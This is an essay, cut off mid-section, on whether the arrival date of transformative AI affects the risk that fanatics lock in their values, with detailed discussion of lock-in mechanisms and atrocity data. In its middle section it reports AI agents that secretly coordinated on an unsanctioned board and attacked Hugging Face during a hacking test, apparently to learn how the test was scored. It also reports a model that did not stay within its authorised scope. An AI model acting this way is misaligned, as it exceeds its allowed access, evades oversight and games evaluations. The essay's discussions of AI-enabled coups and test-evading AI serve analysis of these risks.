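# The arrival date of transformative AI and the risk that one group locks in its values

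## Why the arrival date might decide whose values last

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A familiar worry is that it will stop obeying people, but even perfectly obedient AI poses a risk, because whoever controls it could use it to fix their own values in place irreversibly. Researchers call this value lock-in, a state in which one set of values very probably keeps governing the future for a very long time, whatever others later want.

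If lock-in is possible, it matters a great deal who holds power when it becomes possible. Transformative AI in 1942 would have arrived when Nazi Germany held most of Europe, Stalin ruled the Soviet Union and Imperial Japan was conquering its neighbours. In 1995, it would have arrived when democracies were gaining ground almost everywhere.

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and colleagues think that an open society, with competitive elections, civil liberties, free inquiry and checks on those in power, has advantages over an extremist regime, and that these advantages compound over the years. So "the longer AGI timelines are, the worse fanaticism's prospects become", where a timeline is the expected wait until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. But they add that these advantages matter little if fanatics develop AGI first and lock in their values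 before their own weaknesses undermine them.

Both halves can be true, so it's unclear whether a later date would be better. A delay gives free inquiry and broad alliances more years to bring benefits, but it also gives extremists more years to steal the technology or take over a state that already has it. An ideology only has to survive on its own strength until the lock-in. Althaus and colleagues take this point from the philosopher William MacAskill, who used it to argue that the rise of fascism and Stalinism was a bigger event than the invention of nuclear weapons.

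The winner in such a story could be any single actor, meaning a person, small group, company or state leadership that can decide and act as a unit. That actor would need intent-aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what the person or group directing it wants, good or bad. A great deal of safety research aims to make AI follow its operators' intentions, because an AI pursuing its own goals could be catastrophic. But an AI that faithfully served Stalin would still be dangerous to everyone else. Althaus and colleagues suspect that the very worst futures would come from fanatics with obedient AI, rather than from AI that had escaped human control.

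### What counts as a fanatic

In *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014), Jonathan Leader Maynard, a scholar of political violence, complained that theorists of mass killing give ideology a central role but define it vaguely or not at all. His complaint is a useful warning for anyone who blames "extremism" without defining it. Althaus and colleagues offer a definition specific enough to dispute. They describe an ideological fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain about facts and morals, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and is ready to use any means, including mass violence.

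On this account, a person needs high levels of resistance to evidence, hatred and readiness for violence to be dangerous in this sense. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" lacks the first, because he revises his Nazi beliefs as evidence comes in, and other people could, in principle, talk him out of them. Hatred supplies the motive for mass harm, and a person must be ready for violence to act on it. Martin Luther King Jr. held moral convictions that were radical for his time, but he falls well outside the definition because he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and explicitly opposed violence.

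This is hard to apply to real populations. To estimate the number of fanatics, Althaus and colleagues rely on opinion surveys and use support for ideological violence as a proxy for fanaticism as a whole. They arrive at 500 million to 1 billion people, roughly 6 to 12 percent of humanity, and concede that the estimate depends heavily on where one sets the threshold. It also depends on whether people who endorse violence in a survey would ever act on that view.

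Authoritarianism and fanaticism are easy to confuse with this idea. Authoritarianism is a political system in which a single leader or party holds power but tolerates some private life. It sits between liberal democracy and totalitarianism, where the state also demands complete ideological control. Many authoritarian rulers have no grand vision and only want to stay in office. Fanaticism is a mindset, and someone can have it without governing anything.

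Malevolence, the other related concept, is a matter of personality traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but served no cause. Many fanatics aren't malevolent, and sincerely believe in their movement enough to die for it, which a self-centred psychopath generally wouldn't do. Althaus and colleagues see both fanaticism and a very malevolent personality in Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot, whose followers were too devoted to notice the malevolence.

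Most earlier writing on this kind of risk was about totalitarian or authoritarian government. Part of the reason to focus instead on what people ultimately want is historical. Hitler set out his racial convictions and his enthusiasm for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took power, and Lenin and Mao also had their convictions well before they had a state. This suggests that totalitarian systems were mainly the work of people who were already fanatics. That is plausible, but these examples are all people who succeeded. There must have been many equally certain men who never governed anything, and we could learn from their careers how much the convictions mattered by themselves.

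The argument from technology seems stronger. Until now, anyone who wanted to do harm on Stalin's scale had to take control of a state first. Althaus and colleagues argue that a fanatic directing a superintelligent, intent-aligned AI might not need one, in which case monitoring forms of government would miss them. They add that fewer bad things happen by accident as technology improves. Famine and infectious disease already kill a far smaller share of people than they did in 1800. If this trend continues long enough, most of the remaining harm will be what somebody powerful wanted, or at least didn't mind.

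### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

The essay's best-known claim is that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Althaus and colleagues collected 116 intentional mass killings that each caused more than 100,000 deaths, 266 million in total. They left out accidental famines and pandemics. The ten largest events account for 181 million deaths, or 68 percent of the total, which makes a top ten less arbitrary here than in most subjects. The two exceptions to the fanaticism claim are King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

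Althaus and colleagues also sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and by type of regime. These events account for about 253 million deaths. The table gives the main results, and its rows for motive and for regime divide the same deaths in two ways.

| Grouping | Deaths (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: fanatical | 174 | 69% |
| Motive: non-fanatical | 40 | 16% |
| Regime: totalitarian | 153 | 60% |
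| Regime: authoritarian | 76 | 30% |
| Regime: democratic | not given | under 3% |

Almost 80 percent of the deaths in the top row, 138 million, happened under totalitarian regimes. Because the overlap is so large, the historical record offers little evidence that we should worry about fanaticism rather than totalitarianism. The case for focusing on fanaticism has to rest mostly on the argument about future technology.

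The count of eight out of ten depends partly on how the list is compiled. It splits the Second World War into three entries. Merging them would make the count six out of eight, with two places to fill from further down. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars, which would bring the count to seven. Althaus and colleagues raise both points and answer that the Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion (a nineteenth-century Chinese holy war under a self-proclaimed messiah) together killed over 100 million people, a clear majority. One hundred million is 55 percent of the deaths in the top ten, but only 38 percent of the full 266 million. The wider claim, that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence since 1800, therefore depends on the classification behind the 174 million.

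The classification is also a judgment call. The authors say that they aren't historians, and that their "sense" is that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes in each of the eight cases. They add that even the Congo and the First World War owed something to colonial racism and fervent nationalism, which they treat as forms of fanaticism. That stretches the category to cover all ten cases. They also say that power-seeking and competition were present in essentially all atrocities, so someone writing a rival essay about power-seeking could count all ten cases too. Being present is a weaker test than being a main cause, but the comparison shows how much the count depends on who classifies the cases.

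Some readers suspected that the method was circular, since counting only intentional killings would naturally turn up people with murderous intentions. The authors reply that intentional killings need not be fanatical. People also kill on purpose for territory, for rubber or out of megalomania, so the list could have filled up with cases like the Congo, but it didn't. They add that including famines wouldn't change the picture much. The largest candidates would be the famines in British India, with 25 to 30 million deaths, and Mao's Great Leap Forward, with around 30 million, which was itself a product of ideological zeal.

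This reply deals with the charge of circularity but leaves a smaller inconsistency. For three nineteenth-century cases, the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, Althaus and colleagues use total deaths, including those from disease and starvation, because the records don't cleanly separate these from deaths by direct violence. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts. Two of the eight fanatical entries are therefore counted more broadly than the twentieth-century ones, and Althaus and colleagues single out the Dungan figure as especially uncertain.

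The starting year also matters. In the comments under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader objected that the Mongols conquered much of Asia without thinking their enemies were evil, and that the power to conquer was reason enough. On this view, eliminating fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan. A reply defending the essay suggested that Genghis may have believed heaven had granted him the world, which the reader found weak because the early Mongol Empire was so tolerant of other religions. The reply argued more convincingly that, in the future, a pure conqueror would have no reason to want anybody to suffer forever and could strike bargains. That may be right about the worst imaginable futures, but it concedes some of the reader's point about the past.

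*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021), by the economist Mukesh Eswaran, uses data from 1800 to 2020 and finds that all three factors are associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. This fits the idea that dividing people into "us" and "them" is deadly. But the finding isn't evidence about absolute certainty, and ethnic or religious identity is much broader than fanaticism. Eswaran's model also treats the desire for territory as the basic motive and identity as an addition to it.

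The record suggests that when fanatics take control of a powerful state, the results are often among the worst things in modern history. That is evidence about how bad their victory would be, but the argument about arrival dates also depends on how likely they are to win. We can't estimate that from a list of atrocities, because the list leaves out all the movements that failed.

### Date, lead and takeoff speed

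People who argue about AI "timing" tend to confuse three quantities that can vary independently. The calendar date is when transformative AI arrives. The lead is how many months one developer's best AI is ahead of a rival's. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

Suppose transformative AI arrives on 1 June 2032. The company that builds it might be three weeks ahead of a competitor across town and two months ahead of a laboratory abroad, or it might have worked in secret and be more than eighteen months ahead of everyone else. A forecast of "June 2032" would be right in both cases, but we couldn't tell from it whether one group could act alone.

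How much a lead matters also depends on how fast AI improves after reaching human level. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in three months, an eighteen-month lead is very large, because the leader finishes before the nearest rival has started. If that takes ten years, the rival starts with most of the progress still to come. Althaus and colleagues say briefly that with a relatively slow takeoff, several actors could reach comparable abilities before any of them achieved total dominance.

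Seen this way, their puzzle looks less like a paradox. The claim that extremists do worse as the years pass is about when transformative AI arrives, while the warning that they might get there first is about who leads at that point. Whether being first is enough for a lock-in depends a good deal on takeoff speed. A later date makes the world safer only if it also makes extremists less likely to be in the lead, and it might do the opposite.

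Althaus and colleagues write that transformative AI may arrive very soon, perhaps by 2030, and part of their case for caring about present-day politics depends on it arriving within the next decade. They switch between "transformative AI", "AGI" and "superintelligent AI", but a forecast for one isn't a forecast for the others. An AI that can do most office work would upend the economy, but it might still be nowhere near able to keep a dictator in power forever. Anyone comparing forecasts has to check what each forecaster expects to arrive before interpreting the difference between their dates.

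Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, have also estimated the balance of power directly. As of 16 January 2026, they put a 74 percent probability on transformative AI being multipolar, meaning that several independent powers persist and none controls the rest. Althaus and colleagues report that the figure was 67 percent in August 2025 and closer to 50 percent in 2024. The 74 percent estimate is compatible with any arrival date.

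## What one group would need in order to lock in its values

Being first to transformative AI wouldn't be enough by itself. A group that hoped to fix its values in place would have to meet five conditions:

1. It wants its values to last permanently.
2. It controls frontier AI, because it built the AI, captured a state or company that has it, or stole it.
3. The AI does what the group wants.
4. The group becomes so strong that no outsider can interfere.
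5. Its rule stays stable on the inside for generations.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists similar requirements in its article on stable totalitarianism: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate a large part of the world, and then entrench itself. No regime has come close to doing all of this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Kim dynasty has ruled for more than seventy, but only in North Korea.

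### Wanting permanence

Many rulers have wanted to hold power until they died. Wanting to lock in your values is stranger, because it means wanting them to govern people you'll never meet, whatever those people come to think. Most of us have a reason to hesitate, because we might be wrong about some moral question, and other people could correct the mistake if they were able to overturn our decisions.

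Fanatics are certain of their values, so they expect further reflection either to confirm what they believe or to lead people astray, and they see nothing to lose by preventing it. For this reason, Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics would endorse lock-in on reflection. Althaus and colleagues also suspect that some would keep their values even after an idealised process with more information and clearer thinking, which many philosophers hope would bring people closer together. A person who starts by treating doubt as betrayal won't listen to arguments that might cause it.

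This probably doesn't hold for every fanatic, and Althaus and colleagues say that many are capable of eventual reform. But people usually reform because of outside influences, such as a defeat or a friendship with someone who disagrees with them, and a ruler with total control could avoid these. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that a dictator need never encounter an opposing view. He adds that future technology might let a zealot edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

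People who aren't fanatics can also have a motive to lock in their values. Whatever you value, having power later helps you protect it, and MacAskill notes that leaving the future open might even look reckless. A liberal, for example, might not want to risk a fascist takeover in two hundred years. Still, an ordinary dictator probably wants to keep the option of changing his own mind and take it away only from everyone else.

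Althaus and colleagues tried to measure support for eternal suffering as a punishment. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked respondents whether they agreed that, if there is no hell, people ought to build one and make the wicked suffer in it eternally. Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

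The share of respondents who met this standard was 11–14 percent in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. On two similar items about setting up a system of eternal punishment, the shares were 7–11 percent in the lower group of countries and 16–24 percent in the higher one. Religion doesn't explain the split in any simple way, since mostly non-religious China is in the higher group and Pakistan is in the lower one.

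I wouldn't be the only reader to find these numbers hard to believe, and there are good reasons for caution.

Althaus and colleagues excluded nearly two-thirds of the sample. The participants came from online panels that don't represent their countries, translation may have changed what the items meant, and people who take surveys for money have an incentive to click through quickly. Many participants also contradicted themselves between questions, so the researchers used the stricter combined measure. Agreeing with the idea of hell in a questionnaire takes little effort and is very different from creating one. The desire to create hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several items on fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

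Even if we take the answers at face value, the survey is about the general public. It suggests that someone with such values could end up in a position of power, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

### Getting hold of AI that obeys

Building frontier AI takes more money and talent than any other way of gaining control of it. Capturing a state or company that already has it might be easier. 80,000 Hours thinks that seizing an already powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, and notes that the Nazis gained a great deal of power just by taking over Germany. One form of capture is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters. A group could also steal the AI without a research programme or a coup, but the victim would still have its own copy.

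According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of climate change, pandemics or AI itself could push governments to adopt policies like widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian movement could later take over. Some of the tools a group would need to lock in its values could therefore come from people who were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

A group that has transformative AI would also need the AI to obey it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or let a rebellion go ahead. AI could replace these people, but that would help a dictator only if the AI obeyed more reliably than they did.

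The evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging for him. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The following month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

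OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its AI within its instructions, but couldn't do so reliably. A coup leader would need that reliability in situations nobody had rehearsed, with his life at stake. However, an AI that exceeds its instructions won't necessarily refuse them. METR thought the AI attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. An AI that breaks into a company for the sake of a test might also break the law for a dictator, but he couldn't count on it to stop where he wanted.

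Disobedient AI would obstruct a dictator, but it wouldn't make everyone else safe. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman write that if AI never becomes controllable, they expect a world run by AI with its own goals to be more likely than a continuation of ordinary human politics.

They also argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the control problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and its values would only have to be close to those of the people in charge. A group that already dominated the world could ban competing AI, which would let it use slow, expensive systems and inspect them at length. A group still racing against rivals can't do this, because it needs AI that is both competitive and obedient. Obedience could therefore be a bigger obstacle before a group gains power than after.

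### Becoming too strong for outsiders to stop

Next, the group would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition combined. MacAskill thinks even a small lead could turn into one during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. 80,000 Hours notes that the leader might not even have to fight, because a threat could be enough to make rivals hand over critical systems.

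Whether any group could get this far ahead is one of the main disputes in the field. But a group would need to dominate the world only to lock in the whole world's values. A country that couldn't conquer others might still use AI to lock in its values at home, provided it was safe from conquest.

### Keeping the same values for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument about how long locked-in values could last. They assume AGI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they don't rely on superintelligence. They argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say little about how likely anybody is to do this.

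The institution first has to preserve a detailed specification of its values. Writing does this poorly, since we still have the Bible but can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an AGI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders, or a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain).

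Digital storage can keep such a mind almost perfectly intact. The simplest method is to store several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most copies agree on. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Redundancy can also protect calculations, and a reliable version of a program with *w* steps takes roughly *w* log *w* steps. Both methods assume that errors are independent, but a single event such as a meteor strike could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

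Executing the values faithfully is harder. AI working in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values. Human values seem to be a complicated mix of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if an AGI's values are similar, new experiences could gradually shift them. Error correction can't prevent this, because the computer would be working as intended.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original mind, which hasn't had time to drift. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their conclusions, in case the order of the arguments mattered. It could frequently reset AI workers to a state it had already tested, and have other AIs with less exposure to the job check their output.

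An argument might still turn every copy against the founders' values. To avoid encountering one, the institution could stop doing philosophy and, in the extreme, halt technological progress so that new dilemmas never came up. Values that would not withstand scrutiny could then survive because nobody was allowed to scrutinise them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all sufficiently thoughtful institutions might eventually converge on similar behaviour, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. If so, only institutions that refused to think certain things through could lock in something different. A fanatical society would hardly mind this refusal, which a liberal one would find painful.

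Testing is a weak point because an AI might behave well in every test and then misbehave when it sees an input that the testers couldn't produce. One such input is the prime factors of a huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to recognise. The proposed solutions are to supervise the AI whenever such an input appears and to develop tools for reading its internal computations. The three researchers think enough investment would more likely than not produce good enough tools, but they are less confident about faithful execution than about the rest of the argument.

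Finally, the institution has to prevent disruption. Natural disasters aren't much of a threat if it has copies of everything all over the planet. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust and stopping plants from growing, which wouldn't shut down AI that runs on nuclear power. Biological pandemics wouldn't affect the AI either.

People could be more troublesome, but the institution could make enough loyal AIs to assign a watcher to every person on Earth. In 2022, renting eight high-end AI chips, which together may match the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost around $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output at the time. The argument therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper or the economy growing much bigger. The researchers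 expect both, and note that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They also doubt that total surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space.

Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. Alien civilisations are another exception. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson says that a power ruling Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" isn't really at issue. That is a fair correction, but people would still have to live under the regime until then.

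Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since that is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### Why past regimes fell

Every previous attempt at permanent rule has failed or is still young, which seems to be evidence against lasting lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond by asking whether each of the usual reasons for failure would still apply.

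Foreign intervention ended the Nazi regime, and Spanish invaders with local allies ended the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century. Outsiders can also undermine a regime just by being better off. Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to invade or to show people a better life.

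Ageing and death make lock-in harder because a leader's successor may have different ideas. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and China began opening its economy about two years after Mao's death. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

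These findings are compatible. The average dictator loses power for other reasons before old age becomes a problem, but Stalin and Mao both died in office. Succession therefore matters most for regimes that have dealt with their other threats, which are also the ones most likely to attempt a lock-in. Medicine might keep their leaders alive, and an AGI with their values wouldn't age.

New technology and new ways of living have changed values too. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. It might end sooner if one coalition is already dominant and has as many loyal AI workers as it wants, because a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake the coalition.

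Successful internal rebellions usually depend on the army or the security services joining in, or at least standing aside. Obedient AI in those jobs would remove that possibility. Rebels could still fight a loyal army, but the difference in power would leave them almost no chance of winning.

The reply shows that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI, not that such a world would be stable, and the researchers say that their list of causes isn't exhaustive. They don't claim that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing AI with the right characteristics could take longer. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders couldn't change, and that most people might end up with similar values after enough thought. But they don't assume that lock-in would take a heroic effort, because values might settle down by default in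 a world with immortal people, obedient AI and no new technology to come.

They also don't treat all stability as bad. An institution could permanently protect basic rights and let voters decide everything else, and some such protection may be necessary to stop somebody worse from locking in their values later.

### Other ways to make power permanent

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds several other routes to lock-in. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would have needed no successor, and nobody would have plotted against him unless the copies turned on one another.

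A regime might also design its citizens. Most of the beings in a future society could be AIs, and their makers could choose what these AIs want. A dictator whose population sincerely loved him wouldn't need informers or prison camps, so such a society might not look totalitarian. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give every new mind the moral opinions of the day. That could end moral progress if it depends on new generations seeing things differently.

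Lock-in might not require one group to win. If defending territory is much easier than attacking it, several powers could hold what they have indefinitely. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case whoever was powerful when space settlement began could keep their share for good. Rival countries could also sign a treaty and build their military AI to enforce it, provided each could check the others' AI.

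His most useful idea is probably "lock-in escape velocity". A new world government might be secure for only ten years at first. It could use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty more, and so on. After ten rounds it would have lasted more than 10,000 years without ever planning beyond the next stage.

This only works if each round is safer than the one before. With a constant 10 percent chance of losing power in every round, the government would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. If the risk halves each round, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, its chance of surviving stays above 80 percent however many rounds there are. Lock-in therefore depends on whether gaining power lets the government remove the remaining threats faster than new ones appear. It clearly didn't for past regimes, but they had to rely on human generals, whom a government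 with advanced AI might be able to replace with software.

If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. A group would only need to hold power securely while developing that technology.

### Karnofsky's doubts

One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asked what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought. Natural selection might then take over, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

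Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already raised a similar problem with his own argument that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he admitted that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He thought that technology could plausibly deal with ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the general chaos that limits what governments can control. He saw competition between societies as a harder problem, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and better technology doesn't obviously change that.

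He gave some reasons why competition might end anyway. Within months, the first developer of very advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of scientific progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might turn out to be easy to defend. But he was "far from confident" in any of this.

*AGI and Lock-in* came out two years later and supplied much of the technical detail that Karnofsky's case had lacked. But it doesn't resolve this doubt, because its argument about disruption assumes an institution that already dominates the world, and so leaves out the competition that worried Karnofsky.

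Continued competition might not be much better than lock-in. Karnofsky suggests that the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings could fill the galaxy and do little except struggle for resources. No group would have locked in its values, but the outcome would still be fairly predictable, and hardly anybody would have chosen it. He thinks a truly open future might need deliberate protection from both lock-in and unchecked competition.

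He also points out that an open society can become closed at any time and might then never open again. If lock-in were permanent and had a 1 percent chance of happening each century, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be about 63 percent. This is a strong reason to take small risks seriously, but the calculation assumes that the risk never falls, and a society that knew about the problem could try to reduce it.

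### Some illustrative numbers

We can see how the conditions combine by making up some numbers. Take a group that already wants permanence. Give it a 0.1 chance of gaining control of frontier AI. If it does, give it a 0.7 chance that the AI obeys, then a 0.3 chance of dominating all outsiders, and then a 0.6 chance of staying stable for generations:

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0126

The total is about 1.3 percent, but it would rise to about 3.4 percent if a very fast takeoff raised the chance of dominance to 0.8. These inputs are only illustrative, but the example shows how much the total can depend on one disputed number.

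Published estimates are also rough. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. If entrenchment is possible and a dictator attempts it, 80,000 Hours gives him a 5 percent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It also reports Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours and Caplan are estimating different outcomes over different periods, so we can't infer much from the gap between their figures about how far they disagree.

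Multiplying the numbers is only valid if each one is estimated on the assumption that the group has already met the earlier conditions, and this is easy to get wrong. Disobedient AI, for instance, is also one of the main threats to long-term stability, so somebody who chose 0.6 for stability with that threat in mind would be counting it twice. If the 0.6 already covers the chance that the AI never obeys at all, the calculation should leave out the 0.7 for obedience, and the answer becomes 1.8 percent.

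The conditions can also conflict. A breakthrough that made AI obedient would help the group, but if it spread, it would also help the group's rivals and make dominance harder.

The risk also depends on how a group gets its AI. Suppose that the 0.1 chance of control consists of a 0.02 chance of capturing the leading developer and a 0.08 chance of stealing a copy of its AI. A group that captured the developer might have a 0.8 chance of dominance, because it would gain the developer's lead as well as its AI. A group that stole a copy would still have to compete with the developer, so its chance might be 0.175. The average chance of dominance is still 0.3 and the total risk is still about 1.3 percent, but capture now accounts for more than half of that risk, even though theft is four times as likely.

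## The view that later is safer because open societies gain with time

A fanatical movement is more likely to capture or steal frontier AI if it's already powerful. Althaus and colleagues think such movements are weak today and will tend to stay weak, because fanaticism makes a society worse at science, diplomacy and keeping its talented people. If they're right, each extra year before transformative AI arrives makes a fanatical winner a little less likely.

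### The handicaps of fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues count only three states clearly governed by a fanatical ideology: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its GDP, while liberal democracies have roughly 75 percent of GDP. The Taliban regularly cut off the internet across large parts of Afghanistan to prevent immorality, so they are unlikely to build a frontier AI laboratory.

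An early lead doesn't widen automatically, though. Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones by copying them, so the gap will widen only if fanaticism keeps doing damage. Althaus and colleagues suggest several ways it might.

Fanatics have trouble forming coalitions. Communists dismiss religion as superstition, religious fundamentalists condemn communism as godless, and nationalists from different countries often fight each other. Most also see moderates as weak or corrupt. Liberal democracies can build alliances on shared procedures even when they disagree about policy, and a lasting alliance presumably brings more trade and shared research each year. Fanatics do sometimes cooperate, but their partners have good reason to believe their threats more than their promises. Stalin and Hitler worked together for almost two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Still, China, Russia,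 Iran and North Korea cooperate today despite having little ideology in common.

Dogma also leads to bad decisions. Mao's Great Leap Forward relied on delusional theories of farming and ended in one of the deadliest famines in history. ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy had named it the site of the final battle. The damage should accumulate in science, since discoveries build on earlier ones. Althaus and colleagues expect the harm from dogma to grow as the world becomes more complex. A regime that makes its AI repeat official doctrine might lose to rivals whose AI is trying to find out what's true, although Althaus and colleagues admit that the regime's AI could learn to flatter its masters while reasoning properly in private.

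Talented people also tend to leave authoritarian countries. Russia has lost many since 2022, and over 70 percent of Chinese students who finish science and engineering doctorates in the United States stay there. Better economic prospects may explain much of this, so it's not clear that they leave because of ideology. The worst regimes can also stop people from leaving, as North Korea does.

These handicaps could reinforce one another. A country that drives out its scientists makes fewer discoveries, has less to offer allies, and has to pay for repression out of a smaller economy.

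Althaus and colleagues find some support for this in the twentieth century, when Germany and Japan lost to the Allies and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed. But the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which lasted about seventy years and built nuclear weapons. The handicaps may be real but take decades to matter.

### What Germany lost in 1933

Nazi Germany is the best-known test of the argument, because it combined a fanatical government with some of the best science in the world. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars. It drove out eleven past or future Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber.

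The historian Ute Deichmann surveyed Germany's biologists and chemists to measure the wider loss. She told the Minnesota Daily that 25 percent of the chemists and 13 percent of the biologists had emigrated or lost their posts, and that between 16 and 25 percent of physicists had emigrated. The émigrés were generally more successful than those who stayed, so these percentages probably understate the damage.

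*Peer effects in science* finds no evidence that losing colleagues to the dismissals made the scientists who remained in a department less productive. It follows physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and uses the dismissals as a natural experiment by comparing departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few.

Another version of the study, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, identifies two other ways the dismissals could do harm. A department's quality strongly affected its PhD students, and professors depended heavily on good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. The harm to students would take years to show. Somebody who started a doctorate in 1934 would have been only about thirty when Germany was deciding whether to build an atomic bomb. This fits the idea that the harm from fanaticism compounds, but it also means a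 regime can do a lot before most of that harm takes effect.

### Why there was no German bomb

Althaus and colleagues write that the German nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics", meaning relativity and quantum mechanics. A movement did want to reject them, and it promoted a nationalist alternative called *Deutsche Physik*, or "German physics". According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, some of its members acted out of envy or ambition, because the purge gave physicists who felt passed over a way to get ahead.

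The movement that rejected modern physics didn't control Germany's uranium research, and judging by their work, the researchers seem to have accepted modern physics. The leading scientist was Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. In 1939 he reported that enriched uranium could produce an explosive many times more powerful than any existing explosive. In 1941 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drafted a patent application that covered a plutonium bomb. An army review in February 1942 guessed that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material, comparable to the American estimate at the time.

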